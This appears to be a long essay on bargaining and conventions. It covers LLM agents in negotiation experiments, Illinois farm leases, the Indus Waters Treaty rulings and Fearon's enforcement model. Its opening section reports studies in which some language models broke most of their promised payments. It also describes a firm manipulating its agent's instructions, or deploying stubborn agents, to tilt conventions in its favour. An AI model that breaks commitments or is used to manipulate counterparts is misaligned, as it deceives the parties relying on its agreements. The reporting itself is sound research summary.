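Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, used a game in which players disagree over the terms of a deal and are tempted to break it. Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with chips that are almost all red, and the other with chips that are almost all blue. Players score 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip left over, but score nothing if they don't reach it.

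The players can promise to pay for some of each other's steps, but can refuse when the time comes. The share of promises broken ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models. GPT-4.1, the larger Qwen model and two Llama models from Meta fell in between. Each model played only against a copy of itself, mostly once per board.

Before the game, the players could also negotiate a contract. In one version, another language model turned their agreement into code, which made the agreed payments automatically. In a second version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the other model read the conversation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

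Players together earned 89 per cent of the largest possible total with contracts in code and 77 per cent without contracts. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with contracts in code, 61 per cent without contracts, and only 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares and usually left some uncovered, so the players still had to make further deals on the way. But players with ordinary-language contracts proposed and accepted only about half as many of these deals as players with contracts in code. When they turned one down, they reasoned 94 per cent of the time that their contract made it unnecessary, compared with 74 per cent for players with contracts in code.

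Contracts did less to settle who should gain. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and earn 70 points, while the other would get nothing without help. The stronger player gains from a deal only if it receives more than it gives. The weaker player could easily offer this, for instance by paying for two steps in return for one. Without a contract, no model found a deal on these boards that left both players better off than they would have been alone. Contracts in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. In nearly half of these contracts, the players agreed to pay for the same number of squares each.

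Another type of contract let the players transfer up to 20 of the points they each earned by finishing. These deals were much more lopsided. On the unequal boards, only one player received any points in 39 per cent of cases, and in 74 per cent with the Qwen models. When the stronger player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gained 7.4 points on average. The same models settled on equal terms when they counted squares and on unequal terms when they counted points. In bargaining theory's terms, they could enforce a deal but were inconsistent about how a better outside option should affect it.

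### Hidden information and stronger negotiators

Haggling over a supply contract is closer to the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave the buyer private information about how much of the product it could sell. The buyer and seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and each round of delay made a deal less valuable. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in three tiers of ability, carried out 9,840 negotiations. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium in which both sides draw correct conclusions from each other's offers.

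The agents made a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and, before counting delay, captured 95 per cent of the available profit. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. This delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible profit, depending on how heavily Liang and Xu penalised waiting. As with the used cars that Larsen studied, most of the loss seems to come from how the parties haggled rather than from hidden information alone, since the equilibrium has the same hidden information and far less delay.

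More capable models bargained better. The strongest tier captured 98.9 per cent of the available profit, before accounting for delay, and the weakest captured 91 per cent. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest tier never did.

The strongest models also negotiated for longer, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest, which reduces their advantage if time is valuable. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the extra half-round would cancel out this advantage if each round of delay reduced a deal's value by more than about 15 per cent.

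Ability was a less reliable guide to who got the larger share. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer took an average of 40 per cent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 took 38 per cent as the buyer, while the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35 per cent against the same seller. This pattern did not hold between developers. The strongest Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other developers' strongest models, compared with 48 per cent for Google's.

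The division depended most on how much each agent was told it would lose by waiting. Both sides knew these figures, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment produced. A company could therefore tell its agent to negotiate as though delay cost less than it really does. This is a simple version of Schelling's advice to send a representative who can't easily concede, and it has the same weakness. If both companies do it, neither has an obvious advantage, and the negotiation may take longer. When Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay from the instructions, the agents did bargain for longer, and the companies they represented would still have had to pay for the time.

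## Farm leases in Illinois and the work that conventions do

The language models that haggled over supply contracts lost much of their profit to delay. People often avoid haggling by using terms that both sides already expect. For decades, American estate agents charged sellers a customary 6 per cent commission, a figure that seems to have arisen by historical accident.

The philosopher David Lewis analysed such customs in *Convention* (1969). People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it. The economist Peyton Young (1996) notes in *The Economics of Convention* that the pattern in use is only one of many possible ones.

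Where no custom exists yet, people may still find what Schelling called a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for each party to expect the other to pick it. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon.

Both ideas help with Anna and Ben's 101 stable divisions. A 43–57 split is one of them, but as Young points out in *Social Norms* (2007), it would be specific to Anna and Ben, whereas 50–50 is a convention because everyone knows it is usual.

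### Letting the owner keep it

Suppose Anna and Ben both want a prize worth 4, and each can fight for it or yield. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or losing 6, so each averages −1.

| | Ben yields | Ben fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna yields** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Anna fights** | 4, 0 | −1, −1 |

This is a version of Chicken. If nothing distinguishes the players, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to fight with probability 2/3. Each then expects ⅓ × 4 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.67 from fighting and ⅓ × 2 = 0.67 from yielding, so neither gains by changing. They fight each other in four encounters out of nine, and averaged over all encounters, these fights use up two-thirds of the prize's value.

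If everyone follows the rule that whoever holds the prize will fight for it and the other person yields, nobody has to fight, and a person who is the owner half the time averages 2. As with the coin toss in Chicken, no court has to enforce the rule. The opposite rule, that the newcomer takes the prize, would be just as stable and would also bring 2 on average.

The average of 2 holds only if people take turns being the owner. If Anna owns everything from the start, she gets 4 every time and Ben gets nothing, but he would do worse by fighting. The rule fails if they disagree about who the owner is. Two countries that each consider a holy site their own would both fight for it.

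### Half the crop or two-thirds

Under a crop-share lease, a farmer rents land in return for a fixed fraction of the harvest. In 1848 John Stuart Mill observed that in Italy and France this fraction was usually a half and didn't vary from farm to farm within a district. Later economists tended to see this uniformity as a feature of traditional societies. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, looked for it in Illinois, where tenants run mechanised businesses, sometimes on more than 1,000 acres.

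In a 1995 survey by Illinois's agricultural advisory service, tenants described 1,704 leases. Of these, 935 were crop-share leases, and most of the others set a cash rent. A crop-share lease could give the tenant any percentage of the harvest, and a different percentage for each crop. But almost every one set the same share for all crops, and nearly all used one of three fractions.

| Tenant's share | Northern Illinois (781 leases) | Southern Illinois (142 leases) |
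|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| 3/5 | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.7% | 53.5% |

Soil is better on average in the north, so it makes sense that landlords there keep more of the crop. The survey also included an index of each farm's soil, which scientists calculated from yields on test plots with a standard amount of labour. Even within one county, the best farms could be nearly twice as productive as the worst, but crop shares hardly varied with these differences.

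Suppose two neighbouring farms need the same work, but one produces crops worth $60 an acre and the other $110. With an even split, the tenant earns $30 an acre on the first farm and $55 on the second. If $30 is enough to attract a tenant, the owner of the better farm could offer a much smaller share. In a companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, Burke and Young (2000) found that tenants' net returns do rise sharply with the quality of the land.

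Young and Burke considered several ways in which competition might still determine lease terms. Other terms don't seem to offset the uniform shares, since tenants almost always supply the machinery, and the parties usually either split the costs of seed and fertiliser evenly or leave them to the tenant. Better earnings elsewhere don't seem to explain why southern tenants get a larger share, because southern wages are lower. Better farmers don't seem to have moved to better land either, because yields rise no faster with soil quality than the test plots predict.

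The economists Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck argued in 2009 that uniform shares may be the best response when tenants could misuse several inputs at once. This might explain why there are so few kinds of lease, but it doesn't easily explain why most southern tenants get a larger share than northern tenants on soil of the same quality.

In Young and Burke's explanation, a landlord considers the income from a lease, how natural the fraction seems, and how many neighbours use it. They simulated an imaginary state with three grades of soil, which produce crops worth $85, $70 and $60 an acre. The north has the two better grades and the south the two poorer ones. Tenants won't work for less than $32 an acre, and all shares are multiples of 10 per cent.

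If landlords care only about income, tenants get 40 per cent on the best soil, 50 on the middle grade and 60 on the poorest. If landlords also want to match their neighbours, the tenants' usual share becomes 50 per cent throughout the north and 60 per cent throughout the south.

Even strong pressure to conform doesn't merge the two customs. The south can't adopt 50 per cent, because tenants on the poorest soil would earn only $30. If the north adopted 60 per cent, its landlords would lose $7 to $8.50 an acre, and only farms near the border would match more of their neighbours than before.

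The simulation reproduces the pattern in the survey. But the survey recorded each farm's location only by county, so Young and Burke couldn't test whether landlords copy the farms next door.

### Why some customs last longer than others

In 1993 Young modelled how a custom for dividing something might arise among people with short memories. In each period, one landlord and one tenant meet at random. Each knows of a few recent bargains, assumes that people will go on making similar demands, and chooses the demand that would earn the most if they do. Occasionally someone makes a different demand, by mistake or as an experiment. As before, both get nothing if their demands are incompatible.

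Once everyone remembers only one division, everyone keeps demanding the same shares. Only several mistakes close together can dislodge the custom. Suppose tenants get 70 per cent, landlords get 30, and demands move in steps of 10. If some landlords start asking for 40, a tenant who sticks to 70 risks getting nothing, while one who asks for 60 is safe. Asking for 60 becomes the better choice once one landlord in seven asks for 40. A landlord does better by asking for 20 instead of 30 only once one tenant in three asks for 80.

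| Current division | Greedy demands needed to move it a step towards equality | Greedy demands needed to move it a step away from equality |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | – | 1 in 5 |
| 60–40 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 70–30 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 3 |
| 80–20 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |

The side with the larger share concedes more easily because each step is a smaller fraction of what it has. Unequal customs therefore tend to move towards 50–50, which is the hardest split to change.

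The same reasoning works when the two sides value what they get differently. Suppose one side's gain from the deal is *u₁* and a small concession would cost it Δ₁, while the other side's gain is *u₂* and a concession of the same size would cost it Δ₂. The custom is most stable where

Δ₁ / *u₁* = Δ₂ / *u₂*.

This condition also maximizes the product *u₁* × *u₂*, so the most stable custom is the Nash solution. When demands come in steps, the custom can only approximate that solution, but it gets closer as the steps shrink. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at this custom, even though nobody in the model knows Nash's rule or cares about fairness.

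Other versions of the model give slightly different results. In Robles (2003), *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, the more patient side gets more. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, find that if people deviate on purpose and avoid deviations that would leave them worse off, the lasting custom gives both sides equal gains.

Compromises also last when the parties have only a few options. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young 1996) gives the example of property in marriage. Husband and wife can agree that he owns it, that she does, or that they own it jointly. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other spouse, and joint ownership is worth 3 to each. If the custom is that husbands own everything, wives do better to propose owning everything themselves once more than one husband in six would accept.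 If the custom is joint ownership, more than three in eight would have to accept.

Young warns against taking the example too literally. In eighteenth-century Britain, wives were expected to give up control of their property, and in the model such a custom can survive for a very long time if mistakes are rare.

### What a custom saves and what it costs

A custom saves parties time haggling and keeps them from making incompatible demands. If both sides know the usual terms before they meet, neither gains much by racing to commit first. Young illustrates the lack of a shared standard with the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria, which built railways of different widths. Until late in the twentieth century, trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch along the way.

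A drawback of customary terms is that they ignore the parties' circumstances. In Illinois this mainly affects who gains. A landlord who gives half the crop to a tenant who would accept a third loses income, but the tenant gains it, so the lease isn't a bargaining failure. The custom would waste possible gains if, for example, a landlord with good soil chose not to lease because the only customary share was too generous to the tenant.

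A custom can be hard to change even when it leaves everyone worse off. Suppose people can trade with notes or with gold coins. If two people both use notes, they get 6 each. If both use gold, they get 5 each, because gold is heavy to carry. If they use different kinds of money, they can't trade, but the one with gold still gets 4 from wearing it as jewellery, while the one with notes gets nothing.

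Everyone would prefer a society that uses notes. But a person who uses gold should switch to notes only when more than five in seven of the people they meet use notes, while a person who uses notes should switch to gold when more than two in seven use gold. Young shows that, over the long run, people in this kind of model mostly use the safer money, which here is gold, even when they would all be better off with the other.

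### What ability adds

Following a convention takes very little ability. Biologists use a game much like the contest over the prize to explain why some animals leave a territory to whoever already holds it. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, studied artificial agents that meet in random pairs and repeat whichever action has earned them the most so far. They proved that in a class of simple games, this rule eventually brings all the agents to one convention.

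Well-informed people may still follow custom. About four in five crop-share tenants in Illinois got exactly half the crop. Young and Burke compare this with a 1970s survey of rice farmers in West Bengal, where the figure was two in three.

Ability can affect who gains from a custom. In Young's 1993 model, a side that knows of more past bargains does better, because it takes more mistakes to make its members concede. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, added agents who predict how the other side will respond to recent demands and choose the best reply to that response. This foresight is sometimes an advantage, but if everyone is equally informed about past bargains, the Nash solution is still the custom that lasts.

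More capable parties could also follow more detailed conventions, such as tying the tenant's share to the soil index, and software could work out the terms instantly. This would remove much of the disadvantage of uniform shares. But landlords and tenants would all have to expect the same formula, and those who had learned different formulas might find it harder to agree than they do now.

### When the parties follow different customs

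A focal point works best when there is only one. Suppose Anna and Ben must divide 100 chips, each worth $1 to her and 25 cents to him. They could split the chips evenly, with 50 each, or split the money evenly, with 20 chips for her and 80 for him. If each insists on the rule that favours them, their claims are incompatible, as in the warehouse example.

The economist Alvin Roth reported experiments of this kind in 1985. Most pairs agreed on an even split when the chips were worth the same to both players. When the values differed, disagreements became much more common, although both players knew the values.

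Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. The parties differ over the principle for choosing among deals that would benefit both. In one of their games, two players, Anna and Ben, must choose the same concert. One concert is worth 4 to Anna and 1 to Ben, and the other is worth 2 to each. Three reasonable principles lead to three different answers. The first concert gives the larger total, the second is more equal, and tossing a coin, which gives averages of 3 for Anna and 1.5 for Ben, is best by Nash's rule.

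Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning programs separately and then paired them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, programs that had not trained together usually cooperated. In two games with several reasonable outcomes, the programs did slightly worse with new partners that followed the same principle, and much worse with new partners that followed a different one.

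In the more complex of these games, two players move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect some coins only by reaching them together, and these benefit one player more. The player who benefits less can also collect different coins alone. Under one principle, the players maximise the total, which means always going for the shared coins. Under the other, which penalises inequality, the player who benefits less can take some extra coins.

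The table shows how well each pairing did. A score of 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two principles, and 0 means cooperation broke down completely.

| | Second player: largest total | Second player: less inequality | Second player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: largest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First player: less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
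| **First player: accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different principles led to a collapse in only one of the two possible arrangements. In that one, programs that aimed for the largest total treated some of the other player's extra coins as cheating and punished that player. When the players swapped principles, they scored 0.92, probably because neither took more than the other would allow. Different principles seem to cause conflict mainly when each player follows the one that favours itself.

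Stastny and colleagues use the term "norm-adaptive" for players that accept either principle. Such a player starts with one principle from a list. If its partner seems to follow another principle on the list, the player chooses again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed principles. Making just one player norm-adaptive raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was.

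But a flexible player ends up following the other player's principle whenever the other refuses to compromise. Ben could exploit Anna's escape clause in the same way. Stastny and colleagues argue that, beyond a certain point, a player can do better against partners with other principles only by making itself easier to exploit.

These were small programs that knew each other's payoffs, and their designers supplied the list of principles. More capable agents could probably recognise many more principles and discuss which to use. But Anna can't work out whether to accept Ben's principle just from knowing what it is. The assistants in DiGiovanni and colleagues' example could read each other's code and still missed their meeting.

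### Conventions among language models

Language models can also form conventions that nobody designed. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested groups of 24 copies of the same model. The researchers repeatedly picked two copies at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

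All four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) settled on a single letter throughout the group, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached a convention, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

The groups preferred some letters even when individual copies didn't. When the choice was between Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third encounter, they chose it 56 per cent of the time. They responded differently to mirror-image experiences. After one sequence of two failures they chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. This small difference grew as the copies kept meeting each other, until most groups settled on M, a preference that a developer would have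 missed by testing only single copies.

Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always chose the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. It took between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In earlier experiments with people, about 25 per cent was enough. Groups of Llama 3.1 that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without outside pressure.

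The models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones. The game was also easy because no copy gained more from one letter than from another. Ashery and colleagues left unequal payoffs and groups of different models to later work, and both would matter in bargaining. Affonso found that models from different developers already tend to demand different shares of 100 units. If each developer's agents dealt mostly with one another, they might settle on different customs, as landlords in northern and southern Illinois did, and then have trouble agreeing when they met. If a small group can overturn a convention about letters, a company might be able to shift a convention about shares in its own favour by deploying enough agents that always demand more.

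## The Indus Waters Treaty and what lasting agreements do

Customs such as the half-share lease develop without negotiation, but governments that want lasting terms usually have to bargain over them first. In 1960 India and Pakistan signed a treaty, brokered by the World Bank, that divides the rivers of the Indus basin. It stayed in operation for more than sixty years, through several wars, until India suspended it in April 2025. The two governments disagree about whether India had the right to do so.

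### Who gets which river

The treaty gives each country whole rivers rather than a share of each one. India has the use of the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, and Pakistan has the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. India is also upstream on the western rivers and must let their water flow into Pakistan, apart from limited uses such as run-of-river hydroelectric plants, which generate power from a river's flow and store only a little water. Latif (2026), in *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*, reports that the Indus feeds 80 per cent of Pakistan's irrigated agriculture.

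After this division, some of Pakistan's irrigation canals still drew their water from rivers that now belonged to India. Under a companion agreement in the United Nations Treaty Series, Pakistan was to build works to replace this water, and India promised to contribute to the cost. Anantam IAS's *Indus Waters Treaty 1960*, an exam-preparation guide, puts India's share at £62.06 million in ten annual instalments. Rivers are hard to divide cleanly, and the payment helped make it possible.

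### What the treaty spared the two governments

A standing agreement gives bargaining fewer chances to fail. Suppose Anna and Ben have to divide 100 units every year, and their demands are incompatible one time in nine, as in an earlier example. Over sixty years, they would get nothing six or seven times. If they made a single agreement for the whole period, they would run that risk only once.

It also gives both sides a shared definition of a breach. Under *The Indus Waters Treaty*, "interference with the waters" means withdrawing water, or building an obstruction that measurably changes the daily flow. Trivial effects, such as those of bridge piers, don't count. Other rules limit how much water a hydroelectric plant may store and where its outlets may go. Without such rules, Pakistan might see any Indian dam as an attack on its water supply, even if India meant it as ordinary development.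 Retaliation sustains an agreement only if both sides can tell what deserves it. The learning programs that punished their partners for collecting extra coins had no such shared standard.

The treaty also sets out how the two governments can settle disputes. Each appoints a commissioner, and the two commissioners form the Permanent Indus Commission, which deals with problems first. If they can't settle a matter, certain technical questions can go to a neutral expert, an experienced engineer. Any question can go to a court of arbitration made up of lawyers and engineers.

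Finally, a party that breaks a lasting agreement risks losing all its future benefits from the agreement. This deterrent is weaker on the Indus because India is upstream. If India holds back water, Pakistan cannot do the same in return, so any penalty has to come from elsewhere, such as damage to India's reputation or the danger of war. Pakistan has said it would treat an attempt to suspend its share of the water as an act of war.

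The treaty nonetheless outlasted the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. TRT Balkan's *Indus Waters Treaty* suggests that it survived because it has no clause that lets one side leave. That can't be the whole explanation, because India suspended the treaty in 2025 even though it still had no such clause.

### Two procedures for the same dispute

The dispute procedure was already working badly before the suspension. Pakistan objected to the design of two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, and requested a court of arbitration in August 2016. That October, India asked for a neutral expert to consider nearly the same questions. The World Bank did not appoint the expert until October 2022, and a court of arbitration also took up Pakistan's case.

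India argues that the treaty doesn't allow two proceedings on the same questions. It considers the neutral expert the proper route and the court illegally constituted, according to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*. The court ruled in July 2023 that it had authority to hear the case. In January 2025 the neutral expert decided that he could proceed too, because the court's questions were more general than his.

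The treaty gave the governments two ways to settle a dispute, and they disagreed about which to use. Anna and Ben had much the same problem when each could cite a reasonable rule for a fair split.

### The suspension and the rulings

India also wanted to change the treaty itself, and first formally requested this in January 2023, according to the exam guide. Any change requires a new treaty that both countries ratify, and Pratap (2026) thinks this would be politically difficult.

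On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. In a letter to Pakistan, reproduced in the Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025), India also argued that its population and energy needs had changed since 1960 and that terrorism had prevented it from making full use of its rights. In May the two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

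The court continued without India, which sent no submissions on the suspension and did not attend the hearing about it in April 2026. (This court is a panel of five members. The better-known Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague acts as its secretariat.)

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | India's suspension does not end the court's authority over the case |
| August 2025 | India must let the western rivers flow, and exceptions to this rule are narrow |
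| May 2026 | India must base a plant's water storage on a realistic plan for running it |
| August 2026 | The treaty is fully in force, and India must limit construction at Ratle |

The May 2026 ruling shows how detailed the shared standard has become. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), a plant with larger turbines or a more uneven schedule may be able to justify storing more water. India could otherwise gain storage by planning for turbines or schedules it would never use, but the court ruled out projections that serve to inflate the storage allowed.

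ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) gives a full account of the August 2026 decision. The judges found that the treaty stays in force until both countries agree to replace it, and that sovereignty doesn't entitle a country to suspend its treaties. They held that even if Pakistan had sponsored terrorism, this would not have been a material breach of a treaty about water. In their view, the changes India cited were foreseeable in 1960, were not central to the original agreement, or had too little effect on India's obligations.

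They also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels in parts of the Ratle plant. The order lasts until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision, which the court expects in July 2027. Removing reinforced concrete later would be extremely difficult, so without the order India could have settled the question by building before the expert decided.

India rejected the decision the same day. Its foreign ministry said the suspension remained in force and the court's rulings would have no effect on India's projects. An article posted by the Embassy of India in Thimphu (2026) argues that Pakistan may itself have broken the treaty by setting up a court before a dispute had arisen in the way the treaty requires. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian envoy, told DW that the treaty would not return in its present form.

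Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the ruling confirmed that neither country can set the treaty aside alone, as Pakistan had always maintained. Pakistan also says it is willing to talk. In June 2025 its prime minister offered to discuss water, trade, terrorism and Kashmir, according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension*.

*The river in between* (Business Standard, 10 October 2026) reported that India's terms had not changed. The rulings give other countries a reasoned judgment about who is in breach, but the court cannot make India comply.

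### Why lasting terms are hard to agree on

A treaty that lasts sixty years saves a lot of bargaining, but it also means that a slightly better share brings sixty years of extra benefits. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models this tension. It argues that governments nearly always face both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a dispute over which deal to make, because they have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. Other scholars had tended to ask which of the two a problem was.

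The first issue is enforcement. Suppose two governments can share 100 units of benefit a year, split either 60–40 or 40–60. Once they have a deal, either can cheat and take 120 units a year until the other notices. Cooperation then ends for good and both get nothing. The government with 40 units has more to gain from cheating. If it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, it will keep the deal as long as the other would notice cheating within about four years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it will keep the deal even if the other would take up to about 40 years to notice.

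But before they can enforce a deal, one of them has to accept the smaller share. Until then, both get nothing. A government that concedes gets 40 units a year from then on, and one that outlasts the other gets 60. At a discount rate of *r*, the extra 20 units a year are worth 20/*r* in today's terms. That is 200 units at 10 per cent and 2,000 at 1 per cent. Waiting another year costs the 40 units that conceding would have brought. Waiting is just worthwhile when

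(yearly rate at which the other side concedes) × 20/*r* = 40,

so that rate must be 2*r*. As when Anna and Ben each waited for the other to give in, both sides concede at this rate in the equilibrium with delay. The standoff ends when either does, so it lasts 1/(4*r*) years on average.

| Discount rate | The other side must notice cheating within | Average standoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 years | 2.5 years |
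| 5% | 8 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 40 years | 25 years |

Patience makes a deal much easier to enforce but much slower to reach. Patient governments don't lose more than impatient ones when the loss is measured by their own discount rates, because the wait uses up a fifth of the deal's value in every row of the table. People who have to live without an agreement for 25 years may consider the loss greater.

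The model also has equilibria in which one side concedes immediately, and it leaves out an obvious compromise, a 50–50 split. In the standard models, bargainers who can offer any split and know each other's payoffs agree at once. Fearon defends the omission by arguing that a government may need to win over many ministries and interest groups before it can make a new offer. Long standoffs can also occur when the sides are free to offer any split, if each is unsure how much the other suffers without a deal.

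Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s made their main concessions only when the American government's authority to sign a deal was about to expire. By contrast, governments usually agree quickly on short-lived projects, such as buying a currency together to stabilise its price.

His account of the Cold War bears more directly on what greater ability can do. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union had no reliable way to check each other's weapons without inspectors, whom the Soviets refused to admit. Spy satellites largely solved that problem in the 1960s and made the first agreement on limiting strategic weapons possible. The main obstacle in those talks was then deciding which side would give way on the number and type of missiles.

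Fearon didn't test the model systematically, partly because nobody can observe a government's discount rate directly. The Indus dispute looks like the kind of standoff he describes, since India is holding out for different terms and Pakistan for the existing ones. Neither can turn to another partner, whereas France and Germany threatened to do so when talks with Britain over European integration stalled. But the attack at Pahalgam, the conflict over Kashmir and the quarrel over the court also explain the deadlock, and the dispute can't test the model because one case can't separate these causes.

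### When one side outgrows the terms

A fixed division can also come under strain because the parties change. In Fearon's model, a state is more powerful if it loses less by having no agreement. Suppose the government that gets 40 units a year grows strong enough to secure 20 a year without a deal. At a 10 per cent discount rate, it now keeps the deal only if the other government would notice cheating within about 2.2 years, down from four. If it could secure more than 40 without a deal, monitoring would not keep it in the agreement, however quickly cheating was noticed.

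Both sides could still gain from a new split that gave the stronger one more than it could secure alone. But they would have to bargain again, and the stronger side can now hold out longer. The weaker side may foresee this, as the declining state did before it attacked.

Something similar may be happening on the Indus. DW reports that India has cited new dam-building technology among its reasons for renegotiating. Better dams would let an upstream country do more with the western rivers without a treaty limiting it. India presents this as a change in the assumptions behind the original division, while Pakistan sees the limits as the treaty's purpose. Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration's Supplemental Award on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that Pakistan's government welcomed the May 2026 ruling because it confirmed that the treaty restricts India's ability to control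 the water.

Negotiators can prepare for such changes by giving an agreement a limited term. This also shortens the first standoff, because less is at stake. If the benefits in the example were available for only ten years, two governments with a 1 per cent discount rate would hold out for just under two years on average instead of 25. But if they replaced each ten-year deal through a new standoff, they would lose about 2.4 years each time and, over the long run, the same fifth of the total value. In this model, a limited term therefore lets the parties adapt the agreement but doesn't reduce waste over the long run. A limited term would have suited the Indus badly, since Pakistan had to build expensive works that depended on a permanent supply from the western rivers.

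A renegotiation clause lets the parties revise a deal without ending it. Fearon notes that some international agreements schedule regular talks to do this, and cites work by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos on why governments want such talks and how expecting them affects the original design. The Indus treaty allows changes by mutual consent, but the court held that neither side has a duty to negotiate them. India complained that Pakistan had refused to negotiate, but the court found evidence in the two countries' letters that Pakistan had been willing to discuss adjustments. A stricter clause could require talks every ten or twenty years and keep the old terms in force until the talks succeed. Nobody would go without water during the talks, but the side that benefits from the old terms would have little reason to hurry.

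An escape clause lets a party stop complying for a while in an emergency, usually for a fee. The fee has to be high enough to discourage false claims of emergency. In the example, a government with 40 units gains 80 by cheating for a year, so it would pay a fee of 50 in any ordinary year. It would pay a fee of 100 only if keeping the deal that year had become unusually burdensome. If someone can verify the emergency, the fee can be lower.

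The Indus treaty has no escape clause. India in effect wrote one for itself in April 2025, with a condition for returning that concerns terrorism rather than water. India argues that Pakistan can't expect good faith over the rivers while supporting attacks on India, and Pakistan denies supporting them. Applying an escape clause written in 1960 would have required someone to decide between these claims, and the two governments already disagree about who should judge the design of a dam.

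## Compromise between different values: joint successors and early deals

India and Pakistan want much the same thing from the Indus, so any water one keeps is lost to the other. Parties who want different things can sometimes do better. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI, which would let the winner decide the future of wild nature. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything.

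If complete victory scores 100 and defeat scores 0, the race is worth 50 to each side. But the ecologists care more about large animals and variety of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could start with the habitats that the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik illustrates this with a simple curve, on which a score of *W* for the welfarists leaves the ecologists with 100 − *W*²/100.

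| Outcome | Welfarists | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| Race for complete control | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| Compromise that gives the ecologists all the gain | 50 | 75 |
| Compromise under Nash's rule | 61 | 63 |
| Compromise that gives the welfarists all the gain | 71 | 50 |

A compromise is a settlement that gives weight to each party's aims but gives no party its first choice. In this example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives almost the same compromise as Nash's rule. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, Nash's rule would instead give them 89 and the welfarists 33. Tomasik accepts that compromises favour the powerful and sees no way to avoid this. He also warns that a small movement that expects to grow may lose by settling early.

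Compromise brings less when neither side has anything it can give up with little loss. Suppose one AI wants only paperclips and another only staples, and each values its millionth item as much as its first. Each then values a guaranteed half of the resources the same as an even chance of getting them all, so a deal saves only the resources they would have used to fight. Some agents might even prefer to gamble. If the value an agent places on resources grows with the square of the amount, half of the resources are worth only a quarter as much to it as all of them, while an even chance of getting them all is worth half as much. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

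### Trades between people with opposed morals

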